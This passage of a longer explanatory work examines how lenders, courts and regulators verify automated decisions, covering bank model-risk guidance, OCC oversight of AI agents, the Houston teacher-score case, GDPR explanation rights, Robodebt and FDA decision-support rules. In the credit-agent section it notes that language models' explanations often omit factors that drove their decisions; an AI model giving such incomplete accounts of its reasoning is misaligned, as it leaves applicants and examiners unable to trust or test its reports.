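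Bank supervisors set out what they expected of models in the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks. A bank was to document the design and theory of each model, justify its choice of data and variables, and record how it had tested the result. People with no stake in the outcome were then to validate the model in three ways:

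- *Conceptual soundness*: they review the evidence behind the design, and vary the inputs to see whether small changes have unexpectedly large effects.
- *Ongoing monitoring*: they check the input data, look at how often staff override the model, and compare its results with those of other models. The bank also logs every change to the code.
- *Outcomes analysis*: they compare the model's predictions with what happened, such as how many borrowers defaulted.

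This examination is much broader than any applicant could carry out, and it includes the outcome evidence that a refusal letter lacks. But it examines the model, and the Federal Reserve and OCC explain that comparing forecasts with later outcomes does not test individual forecasts. A bank could pass all of these checks and still not be able to establish why it refused a particular woman in March.

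The guidance also told banks to test an adjusted model and the old one against real outcomes before replacing the old one, and to expect further work if the new model did no better. The refreshed model in Han's credit experiment did no better than the original, so a bank following this advice would have had a reason to pause. However, the bank needs the old model for this comparison only until the new one takes over, so the advice doesn't oblige it to keep the old model for re-running cases such as Case 2270.

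### The 2026 revision

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter and looser document, SR 26-2. The table compares the 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

| Subject | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Evidence to support all model choices, and records of testing | "Adequate" documentation, with few details |
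| Regular review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Changes to code | Only approved people make them, and the bank logs them all | No specific advice |
| Use before validation | When validation isn't feasible, for example for lack of data, with the reason documented and other controls in place | Also for an urgent business need, with suitable controls |
| Banks covered | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
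| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Outside the scope |

The loss of the advice on code changes matters most when auditing past decisions, because a log of changes lets an auditor work out which version of a model a bank used when it refused an applicant. Many banks will no doubt keep such logs anyway.

The 2026 revision, SR 26-2, also sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices. Han writes that under model-risk guidance a bank "must be able to show how the decision was produced", which is stronger than the revision supports. Examiners can ask to see how a system works, but nothing in SR 26-2 requires a bank to be able to re-run one applicant's case.

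The revision does not cover lending systems that use only simple arithmetic or fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. The invented credit formula would count as a model if an analyst had estimated its weights, 0.02 and 0.3, from repayment data, but not if a manager had picked them by instinct. The revision also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the Federal Reserve calls novel and rapidly evolving. It covers a neural network that only calculates a credit score, but not a language-model agent that collects the applicant's records and makes the decision. The bank is supposed to work out suitable controls for such an agent itself.

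The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. It said a request for information about how banks use AI would follow.

### Examining AI agents

Supervisors began asking about AI agents before new guidance was issued. By June 2026, examiners had begun asking banks to map where they used AI in lending and other higher-risk areas, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By October they were also asking whether banks could track and audit the decisions of AI agents, two unnamed people told Reuters, whose report Khaleej Times published as *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

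The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November, then filled part of the gap by introducing a framework for examiners. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new official term for artificial intelligence, and its definition also includes the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The framework covers credit decisions among other uses, and it ties the strength of a bank's controls to the harm a system could do rather than to how advanced it is. A simple agent that can move money may need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

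Law firms and legal publishers have picked out several points that bear on verification:

- Banks should consider keeping records sufficient to reconstruct an agent's significant actions, according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*.
- Validating a system once may not be enough if its answers vary or a vendor can change it, as Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes.
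- A bank that relies on human oversight may need records of approvals and interventions to show that the oversight worked, in the view of Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026).

Of these documents, the framework comes closest to what both verifiers need, because it covers the reasons for a refusal and the record of how an agent acted. But it creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves. A refused applicant has an enforceable right to a short list of reasons, while access to the fuller evidence of how an agent acted depends largely on which records the bank chose to keep and the examiner chooses to request.

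### Reconstructing a trade

Financial regulators sometimes require firms to keep enough records to reconstruct a decision. Rule 23.202 of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives in the US, requires swap dealers to keep records containing everything necessary for a "comprehensive and accurate trade reconstruction" of each swap. A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments, such as fixed-rate interest for variable-rate interest.

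The dealer must keep the quotes, instructions and messages, including phone calls, that led to the trade, and record the times of the quotes and the trade. It must also be able to search these records by transaction and by counterparty.

Suppose a client asks for a quote at 10:02, the dealer offers 3.10% at 10:03, the market moves at 10:04 and the client accepts at 10:05. If the dealer's books show a rate of 3.15%, an investigator can see that the dealer changed the price after making its offer. A notice attributing the rate to "market conditions" would be plausible but would hide the change.

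Unlike a swap record, a refusal notice does not have to include times, messages or the sequence of events. If the bank's agent received a corrected credit report at 10:02 but based its 10:03 decision on the old one, the notice could truthfully cite missed payments as the reason, and nobody would detect the mistake. A record kept to the standard for swaps would reveal it.

The swap rule has its own gap, because it doesn't require the dealer to explain why it offered 3.10% rather than 3.08%. The investigator reconstructs the trade from records without running anything again, which works just as well when a person set the price.

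### One credit agent with four levels of authority

How much evidence a bank needs depends on what it lets its agent do. Han gives an example of a credit agent's work at each of four levels of authority. The last column of the table lists what the two verifiers would need at each level, in addition to the evidence in the rows above.

| Authority | The agent's work | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
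| Assist | Retrieves credit data | The data it retrieved, and the underwriter's own reasons |
| Recommend | Recommends terms | The recommendation, the version of the agent, and why the underwriter followed it or didn't |
| Act with approval | Issues terms that a person has approved | Who approved them, what that person saw, and proof that the bank issued the same terms |
| Act autonomously | Approves, denies or sets the price | The full execution trace, a preserved system, and tests of the stated reasons |

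The law entitles the applicant to the same statement of reasons at every level of automation, but how hard it is for the bank to know those reasons depends on the level. An underwriter who reads the file and refuses the applicant can explain her decision, however imperfectly. When an agent only assists her, the main risk is that it retrieves the wrong file and she sincerely gives reasons based on another applicant's information.

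At the second level, if the underwriter accepts 98 of every 100 recommendations without opening the file, she can only guess at the reasons for most refusals, because the real reasons are the agent's. Approval has the same weakness at the third level. Han expects the problem to get worse, because people who stop reviewing cases properly become less able to do so.

When an agent acts autonomously, the bank has no underwriter to ask. It can ask the agent, but language models' explanations often omit factors that influenced their decisions, so the bank needs a way to test the answer. Han therefore predicts that banks will give agents less authority than the technology could handle, especially where the stakes are highest, and that banks will limit what agents can do when the banks can't trust the explanations. Both predictions are plausible, but Han's experiments did not test them. Competition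 could also push banks to give agents more authority, particularly if examiners rarely ask for old cases.

The OCC's examples follow an order similar to Han's levels. Real-time credit decisions by AI are in its most critical tier, and AI-assisted underwriting is one tier below, Legal 500 reports. The match isn't exact, because the OCC also considers how sensitive the data are and whether an action can be reversed. Its lowest tier is for tools under full human control with no exposure to sensitive data, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*. An agent that only retrieves credit reports has the least authority on Han's scale but would not fit the OCC's lowest tier.

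### Two systems behind most automated mortgage assessments

A lender may have to justify decisions made by a system it does not control. In Han's mortgage data, two underwriting systems owned by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, together handled 77.7% to 90.0% of automated assessments each year. The data cover 4,487 institutions in six states. More than a third of the lenders sent over 99% of their automated assessments through a single provider.

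Han also measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the percentage shares. The index is 10,000 if one system has the whole market and 5,000 if two systems have half each. For the mortgage systems, it was between 3,786 and 4,834.

These figures show dependence, but they don't show that any lender has lost the ability to verify its decisions. Han separates the two in a formula:

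uncontrolled exposure = reliance × (1 − control over replay)

A lender that relies on one system for 90% of its assessments has an exposure of 0.9 if it can't re-run any old case, and zero if the provider will re-run every old case on request. The mortgage data measure only reliance, so they aren't enough to calculate any lender's exposure.

The percentages are shares of automated assessments in six states, not of all US mortgages. The two systems mainly assess whether a loan meets the standards of the company that might buy it, and the lender makes the final decision. The figures therefore don't show that two programs decide up to 90% of mortgages.

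A lender that relies on a vendor's system must still explain why it refuses credit. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but still advises banks to validate the product and monitor its results. From these checks the bank can learn whether the system works well overall, but it can't recover the earlier version it would need to reproduce a past decision.

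Longer chains are harder to reconstruct in full, because reconstruction needs a record from every firm whose contribution mattered. Suppose an application passes through four firms, and each has a 95% chance of still holding a usable record. If the losses are independent, the chance of recovering the whole chain is 0.95⁴, or about 81%.

### What a lender should keep

Most of the records that help one verifier also help the other, so the lender can build a single file for each decision:

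| Record | Use to the applicant | Use to the examiner |
|---|---|---|
| The application and credit data as they stood | Finding wrong facts | Re-running the case |
| The exact model, instructions and cut-off | Testing the reasons, through an expert or a court | Re-running the case and identifying the version |
| The method and reference group used to choose the reasons | Challenging their order | Checking that the notices are accurate |
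| The notice itself | Learning the reasons | Comparing them with the system's behaviour |
| A timed log of tool calls, approvals and overrides | Showing that the bank ignored a correction | Checking that the agent stayed within its authority |
| Validation results and repayment data | Little use for one case | Judging whether the model works |

For consumer loans, Regulation B requires lenders to keep the application, the information used to evaluate it and the notice for 25 months. It doesn't expressly require them to keep a working copy of the model. But an applicant generally has five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so a bank that deletes everything after 25 months may have no records to defend its decision if it is sued in the fourth year. Five years is a more sensible minimum for the whole file, including the model.

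A bank that rents its model may not be able to keep it that long. The bank should get access to old versions written into the contract before it lets an agent refuse any applicant. If the provider won't agree, the bank can limit the agent to retrieving data and have an underwriter make the decision and record her reasons.

The bank can also test the stated reasons on the day of the decision, when the original system is sure to be available. For the applicant who scored 2.3, the bank would run the credit model again with her utilisation at 30, which gives 1.5, and then with no missed payments, which gives 1.4. Both results are approvals, so each stated reason made a difference. The bank would save these results with the notice. They would still be useful after the model was gone, but an examiner would need the model itself to test a change the bank had not tried.

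## Government and employment decisions

People can't take a benefit claim to another government the way a borrower can take an application to another bank. Those who lose a public job or a benefit usually have a right to contest the decision, but that right is of little use if they can't test the evidence. In Houston, teachers received scores that nobody outside a software company could recalculate. Anyone could repeat the calculation that Australia used to assign debts to benefit recipients, but it was unlawful.

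### The Houston teachers' scores

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated teachers partly on a *value-added* score, an estimate of how much a teacher had improved her students' test results. The facts come from *Houston Federation of Teachers vs. Houston Independent School District* (2017), an opinion of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas. A company called SAS calculated the scores with its own software, EVAAS. In outline, EVAAS compared the average growth in the test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty:

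index = value-added score / standard error

A teacher whose index fell below −2 got the lowest of five ratings. For example, with a standard error of 2, a score of −4.02 gives an index of −2.01 and the lowest rating, while a score of −3.98 gives an index of −1.99 and the next rating up.

In 2012 the district made low value-added results a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract, and it set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. It "exited" 20.3% of these teachers in 2011–12, 24.4% in 2012–13 and 25.0% in 2013–14.

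SAS treated its software as a trade secret and withheld it from both the district and the teachers. The district did not check the scores or pay anyone else to. Teachers received a general description of the method, a list of the students linked to them and the share of each student's teaching credited to them. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their scores from this information. The teachers' expert, who had far more access to the code than any teacher, could not reproduce them either.

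Even a known mistake was hard to correct. The district told teachers that it couldn't recalculate one person's score, because SAS would have to rerun the analysis for the whole district. The district would have to pay for that, and everyone else's results might change.

A simplified example with three teachers shows why. Suppose their students gain 8, 10 and 15 points, an average of 11, so the first teacher is 3 points below average. If the 15 is a typing error for 12, the true average is 10 and she is only 2 points below it. She could check all her own students' results without finding the error that lowered her score. A Houston teacher would have needed everyone's data to find such an error, whereas the benefit claimant in the earlier example could catch the clerk's mistake because she knew her own income.

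### The argument about the last decimal point

The teachers relied on *procedural due process*, the constitutional rule that the state must give people a fair hearing before it takes away their property, which for many of the teachers included their jobs. Earlier decisions of the region's federal appeals court require a school district to give a teacher its reasons in enough detail for her to show any error in them.

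The teachers' main precedent concerned two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. By the time they challenged the results, the urine samples no longer existed. The appeals court held that the controllers should have had a chance to test the samples themselves, and that a description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute. The Houston court agreed that the teachers were entitled to a similar chance.

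A second laboratory can independently check a urine result by testing the sample with its own equipment, but nobody could rederive an EVAAS score without SAS's equations, code and assumptions.

The district replied that the Constitution doesn't require people to be able to replicate scores "down to the last decimal point". The court pointed out that SAS calculated the scores to two decimal places and that an error of one hundredth could change a teacher's rating. The court's point is strongest for a teacher close to a cut-off, like the applicant in Case 2270. For a teacher with an index of −3.5, replicating the score to within half a point would be enough to confirm the rating. But the district had already conceded that nobody could independently verify a score.

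The school district also argued that due process did not entitle the teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. The court accepted that SAS could keep its secrets, but wrote that if a public agency makes high-stakes employment decisions with secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy. The court did not consider whether cryptographic proofs could preserve both the policy and the secrets.

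### What the court decided

This ruling was narrower than people often claim. The district had asked for *summary judgment*, which means winning without a trial because the important facts are not in genuine dispute and the law is on its side. The court refused this on the procedural due process claim and granted it on all the others, so the teachers could take one claim to trial. The court did not give them a final judgment, order the district to stop using the scores or hold that value-added scores are unconstitutional.

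On the claim that survived, the court found that teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. The American Federation of Teachers quotes this in its press release, *Federal Suit Settlement*, but leaves out the qualification at the start of the sentence, "On this summary judgment record".

The court also defined accuracy narrowly, as the correct calculation of a score under SAS's method, from the right data and with properly working software. The district won on the separate question of whether the score measured good teaching. The teachers argued that the scores were volatile and biased against teachers of certain kinds of classes. The court held that even if this was true, the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools as long as they are rational. One of the teachers' experts had agreed that fairly good evidence linked the scores to teachers' effect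 on test results.

The surviving claim was therefore about process. If SAS had opened its software and every score had matched when recalculated, a good teacher with a low score would have lost her best legal argument, even though the score still would not have reflected the quality of her teaching.

The dispute ended in a settlement. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the district agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss a teacher if she can't independently test or challenge her score. It also agreed to pay $237,000 in legal costs and to set up a panel that includes teachers to discuss how it appraises staff. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. The settlement does not forbid scores that teachers can test, but the president of the local union said the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards.

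### The right to an explanation in European law

The Houston teachers wanted to recalculate their scores, whereas European Union law puts more weight on explanation. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

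Article 15 lets her obtain a copy of her data and "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

A mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Article 22 could still apply to Dun & Bradstreet even though the phone company made the refusal. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court of Justice had held in an earlier case that a credit score counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it.

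When CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score, which indicated that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that she was owed more than this, and the dispute moved on to what exactly the company had to hand over. A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who listed:

- the personal data used for each factor, such as her date of birth and address
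- the mathematical formula
- the value the company had given her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score, so that she could check whether the information was true. Together, these items would have nearly allowed her to recalculate her score and compare the rule with its results for other people.

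The Court of Justice did not adopt the list. It held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form that was concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this, and the company could not use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

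The court's objection to a bare formula makes sense for someone like CK, who might read a page of coefficients and still not know whether her address had counted against her. But an expert acting for her could find the same page indispensable. The formula was one of the things the Houston teachers' expert lacked.

The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation has to be faithful. The Vienna court had asked how CK could tell whether it was, since a company might otherwise give her false information undetected. The Court of Justice answered only part of this. CK can use her right of access to check that her data are correct, and Dun & Bradstreet has to explain how it arrived at its real assessment, which contradicted the score it sent her. But the judgment gives her no separate right to the material she would need to test that explanation. If the company tells her that a different address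 would have got her the contract, she can't run its system to check.

A company that thinks an explanation would reveal its trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. A judge or regulator who receives the formula and the data could have an expert recalculate the score, although the judgment does not require it.

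The Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The law may also change. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, but they were still under negotiation when the AI Act's amendments took effect (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

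### Logs and explanations under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as *high-risk*, including many used in employment or to control access to essential services. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. This right can apply even when a person made the final decision, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing.

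Lawmakers postponed much of the Act in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026):

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Logging by stand-alone systems, including those for employment and essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| Logging by systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Logging by older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
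| Right to an explanation | 2 August 2026 on paper, probably December 2027 in practice |

The last date is uncertain. The amendments did not change Article 86 or postpone its chapter, so the right to an explanation seems to apply from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027. Someone who demanded an explanation before then would probably have to argue that the right already exists.

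A private employer's hiring system that was on the market before the high-risk rules apply has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so a company could keep using an old system unchanged and never have to meet the logging requirement. Public authorities have until 2030 to make their older systems comply, so a benefit office could keep making decisions for years without the logs that the Act is meant to guarantee.

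### Colorado's statute

Colorado relies more on human review. The state's governor signed Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May 2026, replacing a 2024 AI law. The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

The act covers technology that materially influences decisions about jobs, public benefits, education, housing, credit, insurance and health care. In its official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the Colorado General Assembly lists what happens after an unfavourable decision:

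- Within 30 days, the organisation must describe the technology's role in plain language.
- The person can ask for the personal data that the technology used and have factual errors corrected.
- She can ask for a meaningful human review and a fresh decision.
- The organisation and the developer must keep the records needed to show that they complied with the act for at least three years.

She can also ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of data it used, according to ZwillGen, a law firm. The firm adds that she is entitled to a human review only as far as is commercially reasonable. This could be an important limitation, because a company that automated its decisions to save money may well say that manual review is too expensive.

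*Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), as first introduced, set out what makes a review meaningful. The reviewer needed training, the authority to overturn the decision and enough information to understand the main factors behind the system's output, and had to consider the primary evidence and not simply default to that output. The bill mentioned version numbers and change logs among the records an organisation might keep, but not a working copy of the system. An organisation could withhold trade secrets if it told the person it was doing so. Legislators amended the bill before passing it, so these details may differ in the final act.

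If an employer used a score like Houston's, a review of this kind would let a teacher submit lesson observations and other evidence of her work. A reviewer who considered this evidence properly would judge afresh whether she was ineffective, which replicating the score could not do. But the reviewer could not tell whether the score itself was right.

The evidence also has to be independent of the score. The Houston teachers alleged that supervisors had to make classroom ratings match EVAAS scores. The district denied it, and the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas found a genuine dispute about the facts. If the allegation was true, agreement between the two ratings would not have helped a reviewer verify the score.

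The state's attorney general enforces the act and must write rules on the 30-day notices by 1 January 2027. The act gives people no new right to sue. Until 2030, if a violation can be corrected, the attorney general must give the organisation 60 days to correct it before going to court.

### Robodebt

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme calculated debts by a method so simple that neither secrecy nor complexity was an obstacle to checking it. The scheme began in 2015 and was meant to recover benefits overpaid as far back as 2010–11. It relied on *income averaging*, which spreads a person's annual income, taken from tax records, evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. But benefits depended on what people had earned in each fortnight.

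Suppose a woman earns 26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the year, or 2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the next 13 and claims a benefit. The rule is the one from the invented benefit, applied to each fortnight:

payment = 600 − 0.3 × income

| | Working fortnights (13) | Fortnights on benefit (13) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | 2,000 | 0 |
| Correct payment | 0 | 600 |
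| Payment she received | 0 | 600 |
| Income after averaging | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Payment due after averaging | 300, but she made no claim | 300 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | 300 |

She received exactly what the rule allowed. But averaging gives her an income of 1,000 in fortnights when she earned nothing, so she appears to owe 13 × 300 = 3,900. If the office applied the average to the whole year, it would also find that it had underpaid her by 300 in each working fortnight, and the two errors would cancel out. It finds a debt because it looks only at the fortnights in which it paid her.

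Every re-run gives 3,900. The input is also correct, since she did earn 26,000 that year. An auditor who checked the tax record, the arithmetic and the program would find no fault, because the error is in the rule, as it was when the programmer used 0.3 instead of the statutory 0.25.

An explanation is more likely to reveal this fault. If a letter states that the office assumed an income of 1,000 in every fortnight, the woman will see at once that this is wrong, though she may need payslips from five years earlier to prove it. A letter that gives only her annual income and the debt would be accurate but far less useful to her.

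The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that income averaging, as the scheme used it, was inaccurate and did not comply with the law. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the commission, explained in The Conversation that the method assumed stable earnings throughout the year. That is unlikely for people without standard full-time work, especially students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

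The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. According to Mortgage Business, the government had demanded A$1.73 billion from more than 400,000 people. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and a settlement of A$1.2 billion followed in 2020.

People had successfully contested their debts long before that. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal rejected income averaging in many decisions while the scheme continued. Contesting a decision can correct one person's debt but leave the same faulty rule in place for everyone who doesn't appeal.

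### Records of the whole process

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that explanations of a model miss many problems, because these often start with the purpose of the system or the assumptions of the people who ordered it. They also think it unfair to expect members of the public to understand and challenge the models used to make decisions about them. They propose *reviewability*, meaning that organisations should keep records of the whole process, from the decision to buy or build a system to its consequences and any later audit, so that someone can review all of it.

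The idea comes from English administrative law, under which courts review decisions by public bodies. The courts ask whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, relied on accurate facts and made the decision herself. With a few exceptions, they don't ask whether the decision was right. Officials have no general duty to give reasons, so this kind of review can work without an explanation.

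Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into four stages. The table applies them to the two disputes:

| Stage | Houston | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Did the contract let the district check the scores? | Did lawyers approve averaging? |
| Model building | How did SAS build and test EVAAS? | Did anyone compare averaged income with real fortnightly income? |
| Decision-making | Which students' results went into each score? | Did the office have evidence of income in each fortnight? |
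| Investigation | Did anyone audit the scores? | What did officials do when tribunals rejected averaging? |

In Houston, the commissioning records would have been the most useful. The district bought scores it could not check and made them a ground for dismissing teachers. If it had been required to record how teachers could challenge their scores, it might have noticed in 2011 that they had no way to do so. Cobbe and colleagues advise buyers to make sure they can audit suppliers or compel them to provide information, a power the district lacked. But even complete records of the purchase would not have let a teacher recalculate her score, because she needed the software and the other students' results. Reviewability would therefore have had to include the means to reproduce a score.

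Reviewability suits Robodebt better than reproduction or explanation does, because the central question was whether the method was lawful, and neither re-running the system nor explaining its model could answer that. A reviewer who asked for the legal advice and for evidence of fortnightly income could have found the fault before the government sent the first letter.

However, Australia had plenty of records. The government gave the Royal Commission more than 958,000 documents, and The New Daily reports that the inquiry heard evidence that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. Cobbe and colleagues warn that too much information can hide a problem, just as too little can, and they recommend targeted records that the intended reader can understand. Even a short, clear file would have done little to help the people in debt unless its reader could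 stop the scheme and was willing to.

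## Medicine, criminal evidence and elections

Doctors, criminal courts and election officials all rely on computers they can't fully inspect, but they ask for different evidence. US law exempts some medical software from official review if doctors can check the basis of its advice. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless someone gives them reason to doubt it. In the strictest election audits, officials examine the paper ballots instead of relying on the counting software.

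### When a clinician's review replaces the regulator's

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that helps to diagnose or treat a disease can count as one. Since 2016, federal law has excluded some *clinical decision support* software, which advises health professionals on a patient's care. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, sets out four conditions for the exclusion:

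- The software doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
- It works with medical information of the kind clinicians discuss, such as a lab result, or with sources such as practice guidelines.
- It supports the professional's judgement and doesn't replace or direct it.
- It lets her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

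To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's purpose, its inputs and how they built and tested it. The software should also show what is known and unknown about the particular patient, including any missing data. The description should cover clinical study results, so the FDA's idea of a good explanation includes some outcome evidence.

One of the FDA's examples is a program for patients whose kidneys have failed. It reads the diagnosis, lab results and demographic details from the patient's record and lists treatment options from practice guidelines. The clinician can see which guidelines it used, how the patient's details match each option's criteria and whether any expected data were missing. The FDA doesn't treat this program as a device. A kidney specialist can open the guidelines and check the list herself, much as the taxpayer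 in the earlier example could check his penalty.

Another program reads a patient's record, including her latest mammogram report, and lists options for following it up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics and summarised how well it performed. The decision isn't urgent, but the FDA still regards the program as a device because the doctor can't tell which details it took from the record, whether the developers tested it on separate data, or which variables most influenced its recommendations.

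Both programs give a doctor a list of options, but the kidney program doesn't count as a device because the doctor can check its options herself. Her review takes the place of the FDA's. The other program is a device, which can still be sold, but its maker has to meet the FDA's requirements. For many devices, these include a review before sale.

Explanation can't replace official review in every case. Software that analyses a scan is a device however well its output is explained. Urgency also matters, because the FDA assumes that a clinician making a time-critical decision won't be able to review the basis for the advice. Faruq and Deoras (2026) illustrate this in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation for the agency. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against a program that predicts future heart problems from blood pressure, smoking history and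 similar details, but it does intend to enforce them if the same program predicts problems in the next 24 hours, even though the two explanations could be almost identical. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision becomes time-critical.

The condition also concerns what the software is intended to allow, but a doctor who can review a recommendation may not bother. In the maze experiments, explanations that were tedious to check didn't help people catch errors. The FDA recognises that people rely too much on automated advice, and suggests that some developers may need to test whether clinicians can use the explanations.

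Doctors may also lose some of the skill they need for an independent review. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using it to find growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before the AI arrived and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may account for part of the fall.

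### Tested reliability or reasons

Some philosophers think that in medicine, whether a tool works matters more than whether anyone can explain it. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that doctors have never insisted on knowing why a treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and it is still unclear why lithium steadies people's moods. Trials justified both drugs. Medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a convincing account of why something should work is weak evidence that it does.

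In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend a similar view, which they call *computational reliabilism*. They argue that a doctor is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is correct most of the time. She can judge this from tests of the software, how it copes with altered conditions, its record of successes and failures, and expert knowledge of the field. Durán and Jongsma add that being justified in believing a result doesn't make it right to act on it.

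In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) extend the argument to finance and criminal justice. They sort systems by validity and by whether anyone can explain them. They would accept a valid but opaque diagnostic tool in a hospital, while they would put a system that people understand but nobody has fully tested into supervised trials. They still want developers to pay for explanations where the cost is reasonable. Their definition of validity combines reliability with consistency, which can be misleading, since the credit agent that approved all 32 applicants was perfectly consistent.

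Critics reply that a tool's accuracy is an average, and a doctor treats one patient. Suppose a tool diagnoses 1,000 people and gets 950 right. Fifty of the 1,000 have a rare blood disorder, and the tool is right about only 30 of them:

| Patients | Number | Correct diagnoses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the disorder | 950 | 920 | 96.8% |
| With the disorder | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

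A doctor who knows only the 95% figure will trust the tool far too much when her patient has the disorder. If she learns that the tool takes no account of the disorder, she has a reason to order another test. Researchers could find the problem by testing the tool separately on patients with the disorder, but they would have to think of doing so first, and there may be too few of these patients to test.

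A dangerous rule can also score well on outcome data. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals had sent those patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide which patients could safely go home would have sent away some of the sickest. The model's accuracy on past records would not have revealed the danger, but doctors who could read its rules saw at once that something was wrong.

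For cases like this, London recommends using a system only for the purpose it was tested for. A trial in which the model decided who went home should have exposed the fault, but it would have harmed some of the patients. Reading the rules was easier and safer. It worked because the fault was obvious to any doctor, and the mistakes of a large neural network may not be.

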